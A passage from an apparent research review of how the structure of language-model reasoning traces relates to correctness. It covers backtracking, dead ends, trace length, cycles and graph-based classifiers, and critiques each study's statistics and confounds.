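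Pooling the models could matter much more. DeepHermes-3, DeepScaleR-1.5B and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B are the three least accurate of the 15, and they make meaningful use of only 8, 15 and 16 elements. Suppose, for illustration, that they never backtrack and make 45 of the 90 errors. For the overall backtracking average to be 0.30, the other 12 models must average 0.375. Those 12 produce 315 of the 360 correct traces and 45 of the 90 incorrect ones, so backtracking averages 0.33 in correct traces and 0.19 in incorrect ones. That difference of 0.14 is about two thirds of the observed one, even though in this example backtracking is unrelated to correctness within each model.

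The large corpus also pools strong and weak models, so something else must make the association negative there. The most likely cause is that algorithmic problems vary widely in difficulty, and a model has more reason to backtrack on the hard ones. The thirty problems probably vary less in difficulty, and none is algorithmic. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither shows whether backtracking helps a given model on a given problem.

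### From story problems to case analysis

People and models both use much less forward chaining, and much more context awareness and network organisation, on case analyses than on story problems. They differ most in checking. From story problems to case analyses, models' verification score falls by 0.76 and their evaluation score by 0.72, while people's fall by only 0.16 and 0.08.

However, if scores on diagnosis-solution problems lie between those on the other two types, the overall averages imply that models' verification score drops more than people's. Models go from about 1 on story problems to about 0.3 on case analyses, while people go from about 0.5 to about 0.3. On this estimate, models check much more than people on story problems, which have a calculation to check, and about as much on case analyses, which don't.

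Li and colleagues suggest that models learned to check their work by training on problems with verifiable answers, and so check less on other problems. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that a sum is easier to recheck than a judgement about competing interests. People may recheck their sums silently, which would make their checking on story problems look rarer than it is.

Goal management and self-awareness are harder to explain this way. Both rise slightly in people on case analyses but fall in models. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people keep closer track of their aims and limits when a problem has no fixed procedure.

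### Typical and successful topologies on case analysis

The four graphs for case analysis are very similar. In the table, an arrow means that one element follows another, and a plus sign means that two elements cover nearly the same words.

| Topology | Elements, in the order the procedure added them |
|---|---|
| People, successful | Selective attention → logical coherence + compositionality + sequential organisation + context awareness → strategy selection → conceptual processing |
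| Models, successful | Compositionality + selective attention → logical coherence + conceptual processing + sequential organisation, which contains productivity → goal management |
| People, typical | Logical coherence + selective attention + context awareness → strategy selection + compositionality + sequential organisation → goal management |
| Models, typical | Logical coherence + sequential organisation + selective attention → compositionality + conceptual processing → strategy selection + productivity |

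The two successful topologies share five of their seven elements: selective attention, logical coherence, compositionality, sequential organisation and conceptual processing. Two random sets of seven from the 28 elements would share 1.75 on average, but this comparison makes the overlap look more impressive than it is, because the procedure favours common elements such as logical coherence, which appears in almost every model trace.

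Li and colleagues argue that people and models succeed with much the same topologies, and that models usually follow different ones. Case analysis doesn't support this, because the successful human topology shares six elements with the typical model topology and five with the successful model topology.

The order of elements doesn't clearly separate success from failure either. Selective attention comes first or second in both successful topologies. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that successful reasoners identify what matters before building a solution. In the typical model topology it comes third, but plus signs join it to the two elements before it, so all three occur in roughly the same stretch of text.

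The evidence for selective attention itself is stronger. On case analyses, it is clearly present in 39% of human traces and has an NPMI of 0.63 with success. If people got 38% of these problems right, as they did over all thirty, about 80% of the traces with selective attention were correct, compared with about 11% of those without it. GPT-4.1 both coded the traces and marked the answers, which may explain some of that gap.

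### How experts represent problems

Li and colleagues compare the early selective attention in successful traces with a well-known finding about expertise. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The participants had no pencil or paper and did not solve the problems.

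Both groups sorted the problems into about eight or nine piles. The undergraduates grouped problems that looked alike, such as those with blocks on inclined planes. The doctoral students grouped problems that called for the same physical law, such as conservation of energy, even when the objects had nothing in common. They also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

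In a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems in which the objects and the governing law varied separately. One novice sorted them almost entirely by appearance. The novice put two problems under conservation of energy because they mentioned energy, although both needed conservation of momentum. A physics professor sorted all but one of the problems by the intended law.

These groups were small, and later work complicates the contrast. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh gave three introductory classes a similar task that used some of the original problems. They report findings that differ from those of Chi and colleagues.

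The experts and novices picked out different features. Li and colleagues coded whether a trace showed attention to relevant details, so a novice who focuses on the inclined plane could score as highly for selective attention as an expert who focuses on the conservation of energy. To test the comparison with expertise, a coder would also have to record which details the solver chose and whether they determine the solution.

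## Failed branches, length and review in correct and incorrect traces

Feng and colleagues compared right and wrong attempts by the same model at the same question, so differences in question difficulty or model ability can't distort their results. They used 300 questions from US mathematics competitions, 50 from each of six difficulty levels, and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that goes up to postgraduate level. Each of the ten models attempted every question 16 times, which gave 4,800 mathematics traces and about 3,200 science traces per model.

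### Three measures of a trace

Feng and colleagues measure a trace's length in characters because different models divide text into tokens differently. The review ratio is the share of those characters in passages that check, restate or undo earlier work. The failed-step fraction (FSF) is the share of steps that belong to abandoned attempts.

Only step 4 of the garden trace reviews earlier work, and it takes up 37 of the trace's about 290 characters, so the review ratio is about 13%. The FSF is 22% because the wrong guess in step 3 also counts. If the model had added a step to recheck the final multiplication, the review ratio would have risen and the FSF would have fallen to 20%.

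A failed step need not contain a mistake. If a model starts a geometry problem with coordinates, makes no errors, and drops the approach because the algebra is getting long, those steps still count as failed. FSF therefore measures how much of its work the model discarded, which may be quite different from how much was wrong.

### Right and wrong attempts at the same question

For most models, shorter attempts at a question are more often right, in both mathematics and science. Attempts with a lower review ratio are also more often right for most models, though this link is weaker in science. FSF is the only one of the three measures that correlates significantly with correctness for all ten models on both sets of questions, and a lower FSF is associated with correct answers in every case.

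Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the exception on review. In mathematics, its right answers have a higher review ratio than its wrong ones, though they still have a lower FSF. It isn't clear why, but Claude was the weakest of the models on a separate set of competition problems, so perhaps it made more mistakes that checking could catch.

The correlations are most consistent on the three hardest levels of mathematics questions. On easier ones, some of the DeepSeek models do better when they write more or review more. Feng and colleagues suggest that an easy question can be solved in many ways, so the structure of the trace matters less. There is also less evidence on easy questions, because the analysis excludes any question that a model always gets right. At the easiest level, fewer than 100 traces remained, and they did not report a result.

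FSF is one of 15 graph measures in the study. Several of the others also correlate with correctness in mathematics, but more weakly, and few do in science. Picking the best of 15 measures tends to exaggerate its lead, although FSF's correlation is unlikely to have the same sign in all 20 cases by luck. Measures of style did worse. For example, whether a model gives a specific reason for each check has no consistent link with whether its answer is right.

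Another measure, reasoning depth, is the smallest number of steps that connects the problem to the answer in the graph. In mathematics, nearly all the models' correct traces are deeper than their incorrect ones. A correct attempt therefore tends to contain less text but a longer chain of steps leading to the answer. A wrong attempt might have pages of abandoned work followed by a guess that depends on almost none of it. This is a reason not to take the result on length as evidence that models should reason in fewer steps.

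Feng and colleagues also tested whether early failures are worse than late ones. They found little or no correlation between correctness and the depth of the first failed step, and concluded that the amount of failed work matters more than when it occurs. But timing could still matter, because depth measures a step's position in the graph rather than in the text. An attempt that starts directly from the problem statement has the same depth whether the model writes it early or late in the trace.

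### Why dead ends may only be a symptom

Comparing attempts at the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but not for difficulties that arise within a single attempt. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a question start with a helpful setup and half with an unhelpful one. After a helpful setup, 10% of the steps are dead ends and 80% of the attempts are right. After an unhelpful setup, 40% of the steps are dead ends and 30% of the attempts are right. The correlation between FSF and correctness is then about -0.50, even if the dead ends don't lower accuracy.

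How attempts end could strengthen this pattern. A model that finds a workable method early can stop after few dead ends, while one that doesn't will run into more of them and may eventually guess. FSF would then be high because the model had not found the solution.

Evidence on how errors spread partly supports this view. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) graphs the links between steps to see which steps contribute to the answer. In DeepSeek-R1's traces on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, about 89% of the erroneous steps did not contribute, and this figure hardly changed when a different model drew the graphs. If wrong answers seldom build on the visible errors, they must often have another cause.

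However, an abandoned passage stays in the text that the model reads as it continues, so it can influence later steps even when none of them explicitly uses it. Feng and colleagues found that accuracy rose after they cut out failed branches, which suggests that this does happen. Failed branches could be both a symptom of problems in the reasoning and a cause of further problems, and the correlation alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

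### More cycles in stronger models

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) report a seemingly opposite result in *Topology of Reasoning*. They compared reasoning models, made by training smaller models on DeepSeek-R1's output, with the original base models. They grouped similar hidden states into 200 clusters and graphed each trace as a path through those clusters, with each line of the trace as one step.

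A cycle occurs when the path leaves a cluster and returns to it. The diameter is the distance along the graph between the two clusters that are furthest apart, and a larger diameter suggests more varied reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged about five cycles per problem, while most of its base model's paths had none. The reasoning model's graphs also had larger diameters. Among reasoning models of different sizes, the 32-billion-parameter one had the most cycles, the largest diameters and the highest accuracy on AIME 2024.

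Not every cycle seems to help. All of the 14-billion-parameter model's AIME traces contained at least one cycle, a slightly higher share than for the 32-billion-parameter model, but the smaller model was less accurate. Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to language mixing, in which the model keeps switching languages and repeating itself.

They also trained one model on two versions of the same 1,000-example dataset. The model trained on the better version produced wider graphs and scored 56.7% on AIME, against 50.0% for the other. The difference is two questions out of 30, which is weak evidence that wider graphs go with better reasoning.

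Length could explain many of the cycles. If a path moved at random among 200 clusters, never staying in the same one for two lines running, it would contain a cycle about 17% of the time at 10 lines and almost always at 100. Reasoning models write much longer traces than base models, so their traces would have more cycles even if their reasoning had no more structure. Minegishi and colleagues do not report a comparison at equal length.

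Even if the extra cycles are real, both findings can be true. In this invented example, a weak model and a strong one each attempt the same question 100 times:

| | Attempts with cycles | Of these, correct | Attempts without cycles | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| Strong model | 80 | 56 (70%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Both | 100 | 60 (60%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |

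Within each model, attempts with cycles are 10 percentage points less likely to be right. In the combined data they are 20 points more likely to be right, because most of them come from the strong model. Minegishi and colleagues compare models, which is like comparing the first two rows, while Feng and colleagues compare attempts within a row.

Other evidence from within models is consistent with Feng and colleagues' findings. *TRACES* (2026) labels each step by type and counts loops between constructive steps, such as restating the problem, and evaluative ones, such as verification. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, wrong traces had more loops than right ones across the models tested. Harder problems may account for some of that difference.

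### Whether longer traces help

Researchers who disagree about length are often also making different comparisons. Comparisons between models usually favor longer outputs. *MMR-Life* (2026), a test of reasoning about sets of everyday images, finds that models with longer outputs tend to score higher, with scores rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of output length. But the models also differ in many other ways. Giving the same models a larger reasoning budget did not improve their performance on inductive problems, which require finding a general pattern in examples.

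When a model attempts the same question several times, its longer attempts usually seem less likely to be correct. *ShorterBetter* (2025) reports ten attempts at each of 150 mathematics problems by two small reasoning models. On problems with both right and wrong attempts, the wrong ones were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other.

Accuracy can also fall when attempts are very short. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares the length of each attempt with the average length of the correct attempts at the same question. On questions that a model sometimes solves, accuracy is highest at or slightly below that average and falls as attempts get longer or shorter. Length makes little difference on questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. A single negative correlation between length and accuracy would hide this peak, and rewarding the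 shortest traces could make a model's traces so short that accuracy falls.

How much accuracy falls with length also varies between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorts each model's MATH-500 traces into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaks at 93.3% and falls to 44.4% in the longest group. Qwen3-30B-Thinking still gets 84.4% right in its longest group, only a few points below its peak. The groups mix easy and hard problems, so DeepSeek-R1's decline partly reflects difficulty. But Qwen's longest traces presumably include hard problems too, and it solves most of them. Length may therefore be a much weaker sign of error in models that can complete long reasoning.

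In some comparisons, though, the wrong traces are shorter. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and Balwani, 2026) tested models on logic puzzles that ask whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions. In 105 cases where Llama3-8B got a puzzle wrong and Qwen3-14B got it right, the wrong traces were about half as long as the correct ones. This seems to reflect a difference in style between the two model families, because it disappears when the wrong Llama3-8B traces are compared with correct ones from the larger Llama3-70B. When traces from the same model were compared, the relationship between length and correctness differed across models, but wrong traces consistently contained more backtracking.

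In people, the relationship between time spent and success can reverse depending on whether the comparison is between puzzles or between people attempting the same puzzle. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalysed data on visual puzzles that require working out a rule for changing a grid of colours. Puzzles that took people longer were solved less often, but on any given puzzle, the people who solved it spent about 27% longer than those who failed. Some of the failures were quick attempts with few edits to the grid, so people giving up early probably explains part of the difference.

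In models, wrong attempts at a visual puzzle were longer than right attempts at the same puzzle. Wang had only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so this compares different models rather than repeated attempts by one model. The result was less clear on a test of relational reasoning, where each model made only five to eight mistakes and the direction of the difference depended on how Wang fitted the data. Even among traces of the same length, wrong ones on the visual puzzles contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", than right ones.

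Length can still help to flag doubtful answers. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tests this on MATH-500 with eight models. If you picked one right and one wrong answer from the same model at random, you could tell them apart by length 84% to 93% of the time. This worked just as well for models without reasoning training. But the success rate dropped by 8 to 22 percentage points when the researchers applied a rule fitted on one benchmark to others. *U-Space* (2026) finds that the lengths of right and wrong traces overlap substantially, so length is weak evidence of whether a single answer is right.

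None of this shows what would happen if a model stopped sooner. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) comes closer by checking the answer a model would give at earlier points in its trace. Models often had the right answer and then reasoned their way to a wrong one. Accuracy would be higher if each trace stopped the first time its answer was right, but finding that point requires the answer key. A model that wavers between two options would be counted as correct if it ever chose the right one, even by luck. The gain is therefore an upper limit, and a practical stopping rule would probably achieve much less.

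### Backtracking and branching in abductive reasoning

Mathematics may be an unusual case, since a correct method leads to a definite answer. Abductive reasoning means inferring the explanation that best fits the evidence, as a doctor does with symptoms. This involves considering several explanations, so one might expect successful traces to branch more.

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 27 datasets, ranging from medical diagnosis to failures in computer systems. Its analysis of traces covers only the 21 datasets in which the model receives all the evidence at once. The team took 50 problems from each dataset and sampled three answers per problem with each prompt. One of the prompts asked for written reasoning. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, divided the traces into steps and scored them for features such as backtracking, expressions of uncertainty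 and the number of new explanations raised.

Around the middle of the trace, these three features are all higher when the final answer is wrong. Unresolved contradictions, where the trace contradicts an earlier claim without comment, are more common in wrong traces from the first steps onwards. Salimi and colleagues conclude that hedging and changing course midway tend to accompany failure more than successful self-correction.

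They also compared whole traces from three of the larger models:

| Feature | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that move towards the correct explanation | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Share of steps that consider the correct explanation | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Share of the evidence used | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Thoroughness in comparing explanations | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Variety of explanations | 0.59 | 0.70 |
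| Reasoning from evidence to explanation | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Point at which the final answer first appears | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two largest gaps are the least informative because the judge scores those features using the correct answer, so a trace that reaches it will naturally score higher. The next three rows don't have this problem. They suggest that successful traces use more of the evidence and compare explanations more thoroughly, but include a less varied set of explanations. On average, the final answer first appears at the same point in successful and unsuccessful traces.

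Here too, accuracy fell once traces passed a certain length. On short inputs, GPT-5.6-Luna's accuracy peaked at 78.5% with two steps and fell to 53.1% with eight. Gemma-4-31B needed more steps to do well, and its accuracy rose from 18.4% with one step to 78.6% with six. Salimi and colleagues point out that longer traces may just come from harder cases.

That caution also applies to the results on backtracking and branching. The team compared right and wrong traces within each dataset, not within each problem, and some datasets come in more than one format. On ART, a dataset of short stories, average accuracy was 84.5% when models chose between two explanations and 38.2% when they wrote their own. If the analysis combined these formats, wrong traces would come mostly from the open-ended version, which also gives models more room to raise new explanations. The comparison also pools eight models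 of very different strength.

Salimi and colleagues have three samples per problem, so they could compare right and wrong attempts by the same model at the same problem. This would be the most useful addition to the study, though many problems would drop out because their three samples are all right or all wrong. It would also help to know how reliable the judge is, since they checked samples of its output but report no full agreement figures. Backtracking can't be a useful predictor for every model, because GPT-5.6-Luna backtracked in only one of 684 traces.

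Training made one model both more accurate and more prone to the features that accompany wrong answers in *AbductionBench*. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, used reinforcement learning to improve abductive reasoning, rewarding correct answers, use of the evidence and reasoning from evidence to explanation. The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, gained an average of 7.3 percentage points on 11 tasks it had not trained on. Its average backtracking score rose from 0.69 to 1.09, its branching score from 1.22 to 1.53 and its uncertainty score from 0.87 to 1.37.

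However, these features may not have caused the improvement. When the team rewarded only correct answers, the same model gained 3.8 points while its branching score fell slightly, from 1.22 to 1.16. Accuracy can therefore improve whether branching increases or decreases.

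## Predicting correctness from the shape of the reasoning graph

The graph of a trace contains much more information than a single number such as the failed-step fraction, which Feng and colleagues used to predict correctness. Other researchers give the whole graph to a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell right attempts from wrong ones. They remove the words first so that the classifier can't use the content. It might receive only each step's position and its links to other steps.

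If the last line of the garden trace read "13 times 3 is 36", the answer would be wrong, but the steps and arrows would be the same, so the classifier would give both traces the same score. It can predict correctness only to the extent that right and wrong traces tend to be organised differently.

Removing the words does not completely isolate structure. Longer traces usually have more nodes, so a classifier can estimate length from the graph. Another language model also usually builds the graph from the text, so the graph's labels may reflect errors the model detected there, as with the failed-step fraction.

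### Turning a trace into a tree

*What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the LCoT2Tree method. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, first summarises the trace as a numbered list of main steps, leaving out dead ends and rechecks. The method then splits the trace into "thoughts" at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". DeepSeek-V3 matches each thought to one or more of the listed steps. It also labels each thought as continuing, correcting or checking the previous one, or as exploring something new.

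A thought that belongs to a later step than the previous thought goes below it in the tree. Otherwise, the method goes back to the most recent thought at the preceding step and starts a new branch there. If the summary of the garden trace is "write down the conditions, find the sides, work out the cost", the tree looks like this:

```
conditions --> try 1 and 91
          \
           --> try 7 and 13 --> cost
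```

Jiang and colleagues trained a neural network on these trees and compared it with a classifier that knew only the length of the trace. For each of five reasoning models and four benchmarks, they collected 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, so guessing would be 50% accurate. These are the averages over the five models:

| Benchmark | Length only | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 73.1% | 78.4% |
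| GPQA (advanced science) | 65.0% | 69.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 80.6% | 81.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 60.0% | 72.5% |

The tree classifier also receives a running count of tokens, so only its improvement over length alone is evidence that structure predicts correctness. The improvement is largest on MMLU-Pro, perhaps partly because the tree reveals the subject. In a separate test, trees distinguished MATH traces from GPQA traces 83.5% of the time, while length was no better than guessing. If a model is better at some subjects than others, a classifier that recognises the subject can predict correctness without learning anything about good reasoning.

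Jiang and colleagues also looked for the parts of the tree that most influenced the classifier when an answer was wrong. They describe four patterns: many branches from one thought, many thoughts on one step, a nearly unbranched path to a much deeper step, and a jump over several steps. Wrong answers can come with too much branching or too little. They counted these patterns in 100 wrong traces for each benchmark they examined but give no counts for right traces, so it is unclear how well any single pattern distinguishes wrong traces from right ones.

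### From a tree to a graph of dependence

In a tree, each thought has only one parent, so a tree of the garden trace must omit the link to step 6 from either step 1 or step 5. CoT2Graph, the method of Banfi and colleagues, keeps both links.

CoT2Graph cuts the trace into steps, labels the link between each pair, and then merges steps that repeat each other. If step 8 repeats step 5, they become one node with the links of both. A path from step 5 to step 7 to step 8 then becomes a loop, which shows the model returning to an earlier idea. This merging involves about 11% of the nodes.

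Each node starts with six numbers. If every line of the garden trace counts as a step, those for step 6 are:

```
position                        6
position / number of steps      6/7 = 0.86
incoming links / steps          2/7 = 0.29
outgoing links / steps          1/7 = 0.14
incoming minus outgoing         2 - 1 = 1
incoming / (outgoing + 1)       2/2 = 1
```

A graph neural network then updates the numbers for each step by combining them with those of the steps that link to it. In training, the network learns how much weight to give each link based on its type and strength. It updates the numbers twice, so information travels at most two links. Step 7 would receive information from steps 6, 5 and 1, but not from step 2, which is three links back. Finally, the network averages the results across all steps and converts the average into a probability that the answer is right.

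The network therefore learns which small arrangements of steps are more common in right or wrong traces, rather than following an argument from beginning to end.

### Whether 70% accuracy is good

Banfi and colleagues tested CoT2Graph on GPQA with three small reasoning models. The first three columns of figures are accuracies, and the fourth is macro F1, the average of how well the classifier identifies right traces and how well it identifies wrong ones.

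| Model that wrote the traces | Length only | LCoT2Tree | CoT2Graph | CoT2Graph macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% | 58.2% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% | 51.5% |

Judging these accuracies requires knowing how many test traces are right. If 70% are wrong, a classifier that always predicts "wrong" is 70% accurate. Banfi and colleagues balanced the training data but not the test data, and they don't report the proportions.

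Accuracy and macro F1 together put limits on the missing figure, assuming that both describe the same runs. Let a and b be the shares of all traces that the classifier correctly places in each class, and e the share it gets wrong. For the first model:

```
a + b = 0.705        e = 0.295
[ 2a/(2a + e) + 2b/(2b + e) ] / 2 = 0.62
so a = 0.59 and b = 0.12, or the reverse
```

The larger class contains the 59% of traces that the classifier correctly places in it, plus at most the 29.5% that it misclassifies. The same calculation gives minimums of about 53% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 59% for MiMo. The maximums are all at least 88%, so CoT2Graph's accuracy could be higher or lower than that of always guessing the larger class.

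Macro F1 is more informative here because always guessing the same class scores badly on it. A coin toss would score about 50%, or slightly less if the classes are unequal. By this measure, CoT2Graph finds some signal in the DeepSeek traces and hardly any in the MiMo traces.

The same problem affects a study of programming tasks, where the guessing rate is easier to estimate. *Playing Psychic* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 89% accuracy for classifiers that use features of a reasoning tree along with length and wording. The middle column below is the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome, based on how often each model solved the tasks.

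| Task and model | Constant guess | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a function's output, DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 88% |
| Predict a function's output, QwQ-32B | 83% | 89% |
| Fill in missing code, DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 79% |
| Fill in missing code, QwQ-32B | 51% | 79% |

The classifier clearly helps on the missing-code task, but on DeepSeek-R1's predictions of function output, it does worse than always guessing the same label. Another version of that classifier, also trained on data from harder tasks, reached 94% accuracy but identified none of the wrong answers.

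For code translation, one of the most important features for predicting whether DeepSeek-R1 would be correct was whether the task involved Fortran, a language in which the model was much less successful. This feature describes the question rather than the reasoning.

### How much the links contribute

To find out what the links add, Banfi and colleagues also tested simpler classifiers on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's traces. One received averages of the step and link features but no information about which steps the links joined. It reached 68.4%, compared with 70.5% for the full network and 65.9% for length. More than half of the full network's improvement over length therefore doesn't require knowing how the steps connect.

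The remaining difference is 2.1 percentage points, and results varied by about that much or more between random splits of the data. Some other comparisons also look odd. For example, hiding only the inference labels lowered accuracy to 63.0%, but hiding every link type lowered it only to 66.1%. With 545 traces, differences of a few points seem too uncertain to rank the link types.

In *LCoT-GV*, Jaulmes and Alam (2026) used more data, 8,000 traces divided equally between right and wrong answers. They linked steps with a small language model that judges whether one passage implies or contradicts another. Their network averaged 77% accuracy when given a numerical summary of each step's words. When they replaced those summaries with structural features, average accuracy fell to between 53% and 55%, depending on the model that wrote the traces. Structural features did clearly better than chance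 only on programming, where accuracy was 66% to 70%.

This result is evidence against a strong structural signal, but it may understate how well structure can predict correctness. The structural features included each step's position, which should have let the network estimate the trace's length. Yet it did worse than the length-only classifiers of Jiang and colleagues, who collected their traces in much the same way. The network may have failed to learn from the features it had. The graphs may also have been poor, particularly in mathematics, where the linking model has trouble judging whether one statement implies another.

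A larger comparison also found little benefit from links. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) collected 347,496 traces from six models on medical, financial, legal and other questions. It measured how often a classifier gives a right trace a higher score than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. The best graph network using the model's hidden states scored 65.9%, a simpler network that read the same states in order scored 65.3%, and a classifier that read the text scored 67.2%. The traces were at most 4,096 tokens long, and links might matter more in longer traces with more branches.

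### Other measures of shape

Some predictors use the transitions from one type of step to the next. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) predicts correctness in 500 traces from eight types of reasoning episode, the transitions between them and the trace's length. The features that most strongly predict a correct answer concern how models resolve their exploration. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) uses six levels of thinking, such as remembering and understanding, and predicts correctness better than length alone. Moving from remembering to understanding is one of the transitions associated with correct answers. In *TRACES*, the sequence of step types is more varied when the answer is wrong.

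In topological data analysis, researchers typically represent each reasoning step as a point, with steps of similar meaning close together, and then join points over gradually increasing distances. A ring of points leaves a hole in the middle, which fills in as the distance grows. H1 persistence measures the range of distances over which such holes last.

*Learning Global Hypothesis Space for Enhancing Synergistic Reasoning Chain* (2026) reports that higher persistence goes with correct answers. By itself, persistence ranks a right trace above a wrong one 74% of the time, with a range of 70% to 78% across eight benchmarks. But *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* (2025) finds that breadth of exploration predicts accuracy better than loop measures alone, and that successful final paths tend to be simpler, with fewer loops. A model might therefore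 do well to explore widely but keep only a direct route to the answer.

In *The Shape of Reasoning*, Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025) find that topological features predict the quality of a trace better than standard graph measures do. Quality differs from correctness, since a poor argument can reach the right answer.

### New models and harder tasks

If classifiers learn general features of good reasoning, they should also work on traces from models they were not trained on. Banfi and colleagues tested this on GPQA, with these macro F1 scores:

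| Training traces | Tested on DeepSeek 7B | Tested on DeepSeek 14B | Tested on MiMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.0% | 56.6% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek 14B | 57.3% | 58.2% | 45.8% |
| MiMo | 60.7% | 54.1% | 51.5% |

A classifier trained on MiMo's traces works fairly well on those of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but one trained on the DeepSeek model's traces does not work well on MiMo's. Banfi and colleagues suggest that MiMo's reinforcement learning produces more varied traces, from which the classifier learns more general patterns. A simpler explanation is that MiMo's traces are hard to classify, since every classifier does worst on them, including the one trained on them.

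Fang and colleagues trained classifiers on tasks involving one program and tested them on tasks that link two or three. On the missing-code task with three programs, the classifier for QwQ-32B was 71% accurate. But QwQ solved only about 9% of those tasks, so always predicting failure would have been about 91% accurate.

### Choosing among attempts at one question

Picking the best of several attempts at one question is a better test of structure than sorting a mixed collection of traces, because the classifier can't use the question's difficulty. Banfi and colleagues sampled five attempts from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on questions from MMLU-Pro. Overall, 43.2% of the attempts were right, while the attempt that CoT2Graph ranked highest was right 54.5% of the time. A perfect selector would reach 68.3%, because all five attempts were wrong on the remaining questions.

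CoT2Graph also did better than two models trained to score answers or reasoning steps, which reached 50.8% and 47.1%. Combining it with entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about each next token, raised accuracy to 56.1%. The two signals were only weakly correlated, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes. However, the team set aside 30% of its 600 questions for testing. If the results come from those 180 or so questions, the gain from adding entropy is about three questions.

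The comparison also leaves out majority voting, which chooses the most common answer. Jiang and colleagues included it when they tested LCoT2Tree on difficult MATH problems, with ten attempts at each. For one DeepSeek model, voting was right 80.4% of the time, while the attempt with the highest tree score was right only 66.0% of the time. Weighting the votes by tree score raised accuracy to 82.5%, or two more problems out of 97, judging by the percentages. For QwQ-32B, weighting made no difference.

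Tree scores may be more useful when answers are hard to compare, as with programs that do the same thing in different ways. On LiveCodeBench, choosing an attempt by tree score gave the same DeepSeek model 61.5% accuracy, compared with 56.9% for choosing the shortest attempt.

### Early plans and overloaded steps

Banfi and colleagues used GNNExplainer to see which steps influenced the classifier. For each trace, the program searches for a small set of steps that is enough to preserve the classifier's prediction. When the classifier correctly identified a right answer, the important steps were mostly in the first 20% to 25% of the trace. The team read these steps and found that they mainly set out the problem and divided it into parts.

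When the classifier correctly identified a wrong answer, the important steps were nearer the middle. They often had many incoming links, because the model was combining several lines of reasoning, background facts and checks. Banfi and colleagues call these steps "synthesis sinks" and suggest that good traces plan early and combine their results gradually, while bad ones combine too much at once.

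The way CoT2Graph draws links may account for part of this pattern. Before merging, links run only from earlier steps to later ones, so the first step can have outgoing links but no incoming ones. A step in the middle of a long trace has many earlier steps that could link to it. Since long traces are more often wrong, the classifier might be using steps with many incoming links as a sign of length. Comparing right and wrong traces of the same length would help separate these explanations.

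GNNExplainer can't show whether heavily linked steps cause errors or only mark long traces, because it explains the classifier and not the language model. If the classifier had learned to recognise long traces by their heavily linked steps, GNNExplainer would highlight those steps even if the language model had combined its results perfectly. Banfi and colleagues acknowledge that GNNExplainer can't establish causation, since it doesn't change the trace and have the language model continue from the changed version.

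### Redundant steps and mistakes within steps

CoT2Graph also estimates how much of each trace was unnecessary. On GPQA, merging repeated steps removes 6.6% of the steps on average, which Banfi and colleagues count as useful checking or exploration. They attribute another 49.0% to "path inefficiency", meaning unnecessary steps and steps in a poor order. In the longest third of traces, these figures rise to 19.2% and 72.6%.

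The order of steps doesn't affect these figures. The procedure removes the steps that GPT-5 Mini labelled redundant or irrelevant, then visits each remaining step once, so the path length is just the number of steps left. The 49.0% is in effect the share of steps with those labels. GPT-5 Mini was given the expected solution, so it may have applied the labels to some checks that were reasonable for a model without the answer.

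A similar network could identify redundant steps from structure alone, though not very reliably. It recognised 66.5% of redundant steps and 65.2% of relevant ones, but only 7.9% of the steps that GPT-5 Mini had labelled as hallucinated and 7.0% of the partly wrong ones. The hallucinated label covers miscalculations as well as unsupported claims. Banfi and colleagues conclude that redundancy depends on how a step relates to others, while most errors are inside the step, like the wrong multiplication in the garden trace.

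Guessing at random among the three labels would catch about a third of the errors. The network caught fewer, so it must have labelled nearly every step as correct, as classifiers often do when errors are rare. Its low detection rates therefore don't prove that structure contains no information about errors. Hallucinated steps were also roughly 7% more likely to appear before steps they seemed to depend on, which is a weak structural sign of error.

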